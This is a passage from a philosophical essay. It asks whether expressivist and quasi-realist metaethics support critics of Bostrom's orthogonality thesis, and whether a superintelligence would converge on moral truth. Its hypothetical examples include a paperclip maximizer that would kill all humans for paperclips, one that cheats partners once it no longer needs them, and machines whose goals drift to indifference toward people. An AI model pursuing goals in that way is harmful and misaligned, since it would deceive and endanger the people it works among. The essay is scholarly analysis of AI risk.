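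Dung considers the objection that if humans revise their final goals, superintelligences should too. One of his replies is that humans' final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them. But these drives don't seem to cover enough of what people want for its own sake. The manager's concern for fairness is not obviously a means to food or oxygen, and people do come to care about fairness, or stop caring, after reflection. Dung's other reply, that humans and AI systems are very different, is easier to defend. Something may determine a machine's final goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing does this in humans.

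### How strong the motive has to be

Suppose a machine satisfies the first four premises. It knows that killing people is wrong and is therefore motivated, to some degree, not to kill them. Premise 5 says that this motivation is strong enough to govern the machine's final goals. Internalism does not support Premise 5, because it guarantees only some motivation.

A machine could have moral motivation that is real but too weak. Suppose it minds killing a person exactly as much as losing a thousand paperclips. It would give up nine hundred paperclips to spare someone's life. But it would consider killing all eight billion people on Earth only as bad as losing eight trillion paperclips. The heap the size of Kebnekaise in Häggström's story contains more than twelve thousand times that many, so the machine would overcome its reluctance and kill everyone if that would get it such a heap.

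A superintelligence that makes moral judgments may lack moral motivation altogether. As Dung notes, on many internalist views moral motivation is defeasible, meaning that other things can cancel it, and a superintelligence may not meet the condition that conditional internalists set. Someone who holds one of these weaker views therefore cannot predict the machine's behaviour from its moral judgments without much more information about its psychology.

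Critics could try to close the gap by choosing a judgment with a stronger connection to action. On Gibbard's 2003 account, to conclude that sparing people is the thing to do, all things considered, is to decide to spare them. A machine that reached this conclusion would already have chosen sparing people over making paperclips, so critics would not need to show that its moral motive could outweigh its desire for paperclips. But the maximizer concludes that the thing to do, all things considered, is to make paperclips. Critics would have to claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would conclude otherwise. This is a much bolder claim than that it would have some objection to killing, so premise 2 would need a much stronger defence.

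Every version of the argument faces the same trade-off. If a moral judgment needs to include only a weak motive, it is easier to believe that a clever machine would make such judgments, but they would do little to protect us. If the motive must be strong enough to control what the machine does, we would be safe from any machine that made the right judgments, but its intelligence gives us less reason to expect it to make them.

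If every sufficiently intelligent agent had even a weak moral motive, and not merely as a means to something else, that would be an exception to Bostrom's thesis, for the same reason that limited his appeal to overriding desires. In practice, such a motive might lead a machine to spare people only when it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

Häggström thinks we should give the Moral Realism Tall Order some probability between zero and one. The chance that it is true then lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it. He admits it is unclear how to assign probabilities to claims in metaethics. Expressivists have a particular reason to share this worry. On their view, to say that a machine would know right from wrong is partly to endorse its judgments, and further evidence about the machine could not simply confirm an endorsement. They can still ask how likely it is that the machines people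 build will oppose killing strongly enough to refrain from it, which is a question about how the machines work and how people train them.

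## Whether moral truth would draw an able inquirer toward it

Critics of Bostrom's thesis still need a reason to think that a superintelligence would know right from wrong. Perhaps the best one left to them is that able inquirers tend to find the truth wherever there is truth to find. Two surveyors may begin a hundred metres apart about the height of a mountain, but as their instruments improve, their estimates will move closer together. Quasi-realists say that there are moral truths, and that these hold whatever anyone thinks. It seems they should expect able inquirers to approach those truths too, and a superintelligence to come closest. (Smith also predicted convergence, but he based it on what full rationality requires of desires.)

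Moral realists can also compare morality with mathematics. A machine that could take over the world would certainly know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. It wouldn't have learned these things by observation, so it must be able to reason its way to truths that no instrument detects. Moral truths may be of the same kind. We can imagine a brilliant thinker who rejects the theory of evolution, but we would be surprised to meet one, and a realist will say that a brilliant paperclip maximizer should surprise us just as much.

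An expressivist could avoid the argument by giving up minimalism, because she would then not have to say that there are moral truths. Tristram McPherson argues in "Expressivism without Minimalism" (2022) that expressivists would lose less by this than most people suppose. But Blackburn and Gibbard want to keep moral truth, so they have to explain why inquirers would not be drawn to it as they are to other truths.

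### What is left to disagree about

The argument treats quasi-realists as realists, and it is not obvious how they could object. They agree with realists that cruelty really is wrong and that we know it. In "Meta-Ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism" (2004), Jamie Dreier pointed out that minimalism about truth spreads to facts, properties and beliefs, until there seems to be no sentence that realists accept and quasi-realists reject.

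Dreier looks for the difference between realists and expressivists in what each side uses to explain moral thought. Golub's *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2* summarizes the contrast. To explain what a woman's thinking that cruelty is wrong consists in, realists mention moral facts or properties, while expressivists mention desire-like attitudes. A quasi-realist will readily add that cruelty has the property of being wrong, but in saying so the quasi-realist is giving an opinion of cruelty, and the explanation of the woman's thought was complete without it.

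Blackburn makes a similar claim about why people moralize at all. He denies that "any kind of awareness of an area of reality" explains it, in a passage quoted in Golub's *Expressivism and realist explanations*. Blackburn's claim is about what causes people to moralize, whereas Dreier's is about what a moral thought is, and someone could accept one without the other. The causal claim matters more for convergence.

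When two surveyors agree on a mountain's height, their agreement is evidence of that height because the same mountain affects both sets of instruments. If it had been fifty metres taller, both readings would have been higher. Two brothers who believe in ghosts because their grandmother did also agree, but ghosts did not cause their agreement. Even a very clever child with a different grandmother would probably not share their belief.

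Even in mathematics, where numbers do not affect anyone's instruments, the truth of a theorem can help to explain why careful people come to believe it. Anyone who accepts the axioms but denies the theorem contradicts herself, and further reasoning tends to expose the contradiction. Mistakes in arithmetic also make any goal harder to achieve; a paperclip maximizer that multiplies badly, for example, might order too little steel.

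Neither the need for consistency nor the need for accurate predictions seems to correct a mistaken moral view. A coherent Caligula contradicts nothing that he accepts. A paperclip maximizer that thinks killing is fine can predict just as well how much people will resist being killed, so it makes no fewer paperclips because of its opinion. Moral truth would have to correct such minds in another way, and expressivists deny that moral facts play any such part in forming our moral views.

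### Realists who are no better placed

Some critics of Dreier's test are sympathetic to expressivism. Golub objects that many realists don't explain moral thought by the influence of moral facts either. Non-naturalist realists, as Street describes them, hold that moral truths are irreducibly normative and play no role in causal explanations. Golub has since argued that any explanatory test will either conflict with minimalism or leave out some standard form of realism.

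Simpson (2017) suggests a solution to the problem of creeping minimalism. He thinks expressivists are distinctive because they explain moral language and thought without using the notion of representation, or anything that could plausibly reduce to it. In *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, however, Akhlaghi separates two versions of the problem and concludes that the more serious one has no solution that all parties can accept.

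The critic's argument depends on whether anything connects moral truths to what inquirers end up believing, not on who counts as a realist. A non-naturalist who denies that moral facts cause anything has to find some other connection, and the comparison with mathematics provides one only if false moral views turn out to be incoherent. Otherwise she is in the same position as the expressivist, and can be certain that killing people for paperclips is objectively wrong while having no reason to expect a machine to discover this.

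Value naturalists can more easily explain how moral truth would draw an inquirer toward it, because they hold that moral facts have effects. On their account, moral facts are a kind of natural fact, much as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Sterelny and Fraser, for example, argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. On their view, true moral beliefs help people deal with one another successfully, and natural selection favoured such beliefs partly because they were true, though this is only one part of a complicated history.

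If moral truths are facts about what supports cooperation, a machine that had to live among equals might well converge on them, because mistakes about cooperation would hurt it. It would learn, for example, that partners desert those who cheat them. But a maximizer could use that knowledge to delay cheating until it no longer needed partners. If "cheating is wrong" only states a fact about what undermines cooperation, someone can believe it and not mind cheating. This account of moral knowledge therefore gives up internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, which critics of the orthogonality thesis needed to get from knowledge to goals.

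### The injustice that caused the revolt

Ordinary people do use moral facts to explain things. A historian may write that the injustice of a grain levy caused a revolt. Realists such as Nicholas Sturgeon have emphasized explanations like this, because if injustice can cause a revolt, it can presumably also affect what people believe about injustice. Blackburn discusses them in "Just Causes" (1991) and thinks expressivists can accept them. That looks like a problem for anyone who distinguishes expressivists by their refusal to use moral facts to explain things.

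On the usual quasi-realist reading, as Sinclair and Chamberlain describe it, a moral word in an explanation picks out whatever non-moral feature the speaker thinks makes the thing good or bad. The historian thinks the levy was unjust because it took grain that families needed to survive the winter. So her explanation amounts to saying that the levy caused the revolt by taking that grain, a claim other historians can check in the records.

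A courtier who thought the levy just could agree about the grain, the hunger and the revolt, and disagree only about calling any of it injustice.

The same reading works for explanations of belief. A woman says, "I think the levy was unjust because it *was* unjust." On the quasi-realist account, she means that she formed her view in response to the feature that, by her standards, makes such levies unjust. Her explanation can be false even if the levy was unjust, for example if her real reason for objecting is that her family disliked the king.

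So moral explanations do let facts shape moral beliefs, but those facts are about grain and hunger. A superintelligence would presumably learn them in great detail. This doesn't settle the matter for the critic, because the same hunger that the historian condemns leaves the courtier indifferent. Surveyors can correct a faulty instrument by checking it against the mountain, but learning more about the hunger doesn't show the courtier that his response is faulty unless he already accepts standards that condemn it.

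Gibbard goes further than Blackburn. According to Golub's *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, Gibbard thinks that natural properties realize normative concepts and that some causal explanations involving normative facts are legitimate. If so, the natural property that constitutes goodness may have helped cause our tendency to value people who return favours. Golub doubts that this would explain enough. If moral thinking exists to help people coordinate, other tendencies would have served that purpose equally well, so we still wouldn't know why our ancestors acquired one that leads to the truth.

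### Street's dilemma

Street turns this gap into an argument against quasi-realism. Her paper "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery" (2011) argues that quasi-realists cannot both talk like realists and avoid the realists' problems. In outline:

1. Quasi-realists say that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. Natural selection strongly influenced what human beings value.
3. This influence pushed our values toward the independent moral truths, or away from them, or in a direction that had nothing to do with them.
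4. If it pushed them toward the truths, quasi-realists have to explain how, or else admit to an extraordinary piece of luck.
5. If it did not, our moral judgments are probably hopeless.
6. Quasi-realists can escape by giving up independent moral truths, but then they no longer imitate realism.

She doesn't think it helps to say that people have reflected a great deal since natural selection shaped their values. Someone who starts from badly mistaken values and makes them more coherent will still have mistaken values.

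Street contrasts our beliefs about value with our beliefs about nearby objects. Selection favoured noticing logs because the logs were really there and people who missed them tripped, which gives us a reason to trust our eyesight. Selection also favoured valuing survival, but valuing it kept people out of danger whether or not survival was really valuable.

She targets the independence in the first step, and quasi-realists can say that she reads too much into it. On Blackburn's reading, someone who says that dogfighting would be wrong whatever anyone thought is taking a moral stand on dogfighting, and need not picture a realm of truths that humans might have missed completely.

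### Answering from inside

Gibbard replied to Street in "How Much Realism?" (2011). Golub explains that Gibbard and Blackburn both defend our moral judgment by using it. For example, we are very sure that nobody can have a reason to torture children for fun. Whatever gave us our horror of torture moved us toward the truth in that case, since torturing children *is* horrible. Gibbard thinks that anyone who demands more than this has not understood what moral claims express.

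Gibbard also says that quasi-realists can copy a realist who rejects causal models of moral knowledge, but cannot copy the claim that we must start from wrongness as an objective matter of fact to explain how judgments of wrongness work. So he accepts part of what Street offers him in her sixth step, but he gives up only a theory about moral judgment. He still holds that torture would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it. Sinclair and Chamberlain think this is all quasi-realists should want, because their aim was to save what ordinary people assume when they moralize, and ordinary people do not assume theories about where moral beliefs come from.

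Still, the reply can seem too easy. Dreier (2012) draws a comparison with our beliefs about temperature. Someone who asked why so many of them are true would want to hear about our sensitivity to heat, and why ancestors who couldn't detect it left fewer descendants. A list of the beliefs with a separate defence of each would not satisfy her.

Dreier nevertheless thinks that quasi-realists may not need to give a similar explanation. He imagines a language growing in stages. At first, people have likes and dislikes but no words for expressing them, and nobody would ask why these match the moral facts. Then they acquire expressive words, and later "true" and "fact" in the minimal sense. None of these additions commits them to anything new, so it is hard to see when an explanation would become necessary.

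Golub answers that if minimalism is right, the early attitudes already counted as moral beliefs, and one can ask why so many of them are true. Sinclair and Chamberlain support him by distinguishing between having an attitude and endorsing it. A man's brain chemistry may leave him with a contempt for beggars that he wishes he didn't have. For a quasi-realist, to think an attitude true is to endorse it, so it is a real question why people's attitudes should be worth endorsing.

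Golub's own explanation appeals to inherited tendencies. People tend to dislike pain and to value returning favours. Pain is bad and returning favours is good, so we should expect people with these tendencies to get a lot right. One objection is that this leaves the match between the tendencies and the truths unexplained. Golub replies that we should demand a deeper explanation only for kinds of thought whose function is to track facts. If expressivists are right, moral thought does not have that function. Astrology does have it and fails at it, so an astrologer needs to explain how the stars affect his beliefs.

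Sinclair and Chamberlain think that quasi-realists can say a little more. Their explanation covers moral beliefs that people form after well-informed, impartial reflection:

1. What makes acts right or wrong is, most probably, features such as whether they cause pain or help people to survive.
2. Reflection of this kind generally makes us aware of those features.
3. Once aware of them, we generally respond with appropriate moral beliefs.

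The first claim is moral. The others are partly about human psychology, and further research could refute them. That seems to be as much as anyone could ask of an expressivist, and it explains why a decent person might trust her considered opinions. But this explanation depends on how *we* respond to pain once we notice it.

### A mind with another history

Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up in the conditions of hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such people could be good observers who saw that their brothers suffered, and they might know far more than we do about the biology of suffering, without concluding that they should stop the killing.

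A quasi-realist will say that they are wrong to kill their brothers, but she can't extend her explanation of human reliability to them. They satisfy the first two of Sinclair and Chamberlain's claims, since suffering matters and they are aware of it, but they do not respond to it appropriately. Golub answers the worry that we were merely lucky by arguing that we could not easily have had very different values, because in any situation close to the actual one our ancestors would have followed the same evolutionary path. His defence is just as limited, because a superintelligence did not follow that path.

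Street's dilemma therefore gives critics of Bostrom's thesis little support. If quasi-realists claim that our values match independent moral truths but can offer no mechanism for the match, then humans were lucky, and there is no reason to expect a machine with different origins to be lucky too. If they give up independent truths, there are none for the machine to approach. Critics would benefit only if quasi-realists could describe a general mechanism by which moral truth shapes the beliefs of anyone who thinks hard enough, but expressivists deny that such a mechanism exists.

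A paperclip maximizer with moral attitudes could also use Gibbard's reply. If it found that a careless engineer had given it its love of paperclips, it could conclude that it was fortunate to have been made that way, since paperclips are what matters. We can still call it mistaken, but that gives us no grounds for predicting that it will change its mind.

A machine that learned from human writing would be less foreign. It would share some of our history, and might pick up some of our responses along with our vocabulary. If we expect it to share our moral views, we are then relying on what it learned from us, so we should expect less agreement from a machine that learned from something else.

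### One resting place or several

So far the choice has looked like one between a single destination for all intelligent minds and no limit on where they end up. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that there is something in between. If an AI revises its final goal as it reflects, we can think of the goal as moving along a path through the space of possible goals, and ask at which points it could come to rest. The orthogonality thesis suggests that most points are possible resting places. Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent learns the moral truth and acts on it, suggests that there is only one. But there might be five, or five thousand. (There might also be none, if reflection never settles.)

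A toy example shows how much the result of reflection depends on the way a mind reflects. The machines in it care about only two things, people and paperclips, and each has a score from 0 to 100 for how much of its concern goes to people. The table shows the scores of two machines, which start at 60 and 40, through three rounds of reflection under different rules.

| What each round of reflection does | From 60 | From 40 | Where a machine can come to rest |
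|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the score alone | 60, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 40 | Anywhere |
| Moves the score halfway to 100 | 80, 90, 95 | 70, 85, 92.5 | Only at 100 |
| Doubles the score's distance from 50, as far as the scale allows | 70, 90, 100 | 30, 10, 0 | At 0 or 100, or at exactly 50 |

Under the last rule, the machines start fairly close together and end up as far apart as they can be. Each reflects in the same way and becomes more single-minded, like the Caligula who trained himself out of pity. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a given end point its basin of attraction. Häggström says that in such a world, the main task for people who want safe AI would be to find out which end points are good and start the machine in the basin of one of them. They would have less freedom than if any goal could be stable, but more than if only one could.

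A quasi-realist can believe in a single moral truth and still accept that inquirers could settle on many different stable goals. Most quasi-realists do think that there is a single moral truth. Blackburn argued for this in *Spreading the Word*, and Sinclair and Chamberlain agree, though they add that quasi-realism does not require it. On their account, the moral truth corresponds to the set of attitudes that would result from taking every opportunity for improvement. But a quasi-realist judges improvement by her own standards, and a machine that began with other standards could make every improvement it thought possible and end up with attitudes she finds appalling.

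A quasi-realist can also accept that all intelligent machines would end up with the same values. Railton might be right that learning about the world and learning to respond to others go together, and engineers might find that only a few kinds of training produce a superintelligence. Either could leave very few sets of values that such machines would end up with, for reasons that have nothing to do with moral facts. She would still have to examine the values they shared before welcoming the convergence. If the machines all became indifferent to suffering, she would say they were all mistaken.

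Expressivism removes one reason to expect all able inquirers to settle on the same goals, which is that moral truth would correct them. It does not support the claim that nearly every goal is stable. For a pure maximizer, that claim rests on Häggström's argument that an agent judges any new goal by the goal it already has. An expressivist has some reason to expect minds with mixed concerns to settle on different goals, because they revise their attitudes by standards that are themselves attitudes, and these standards can differ. But minds with different standards can still settle on the same goals, and only a study of how particular machines learn and reflect could show how often that happens.
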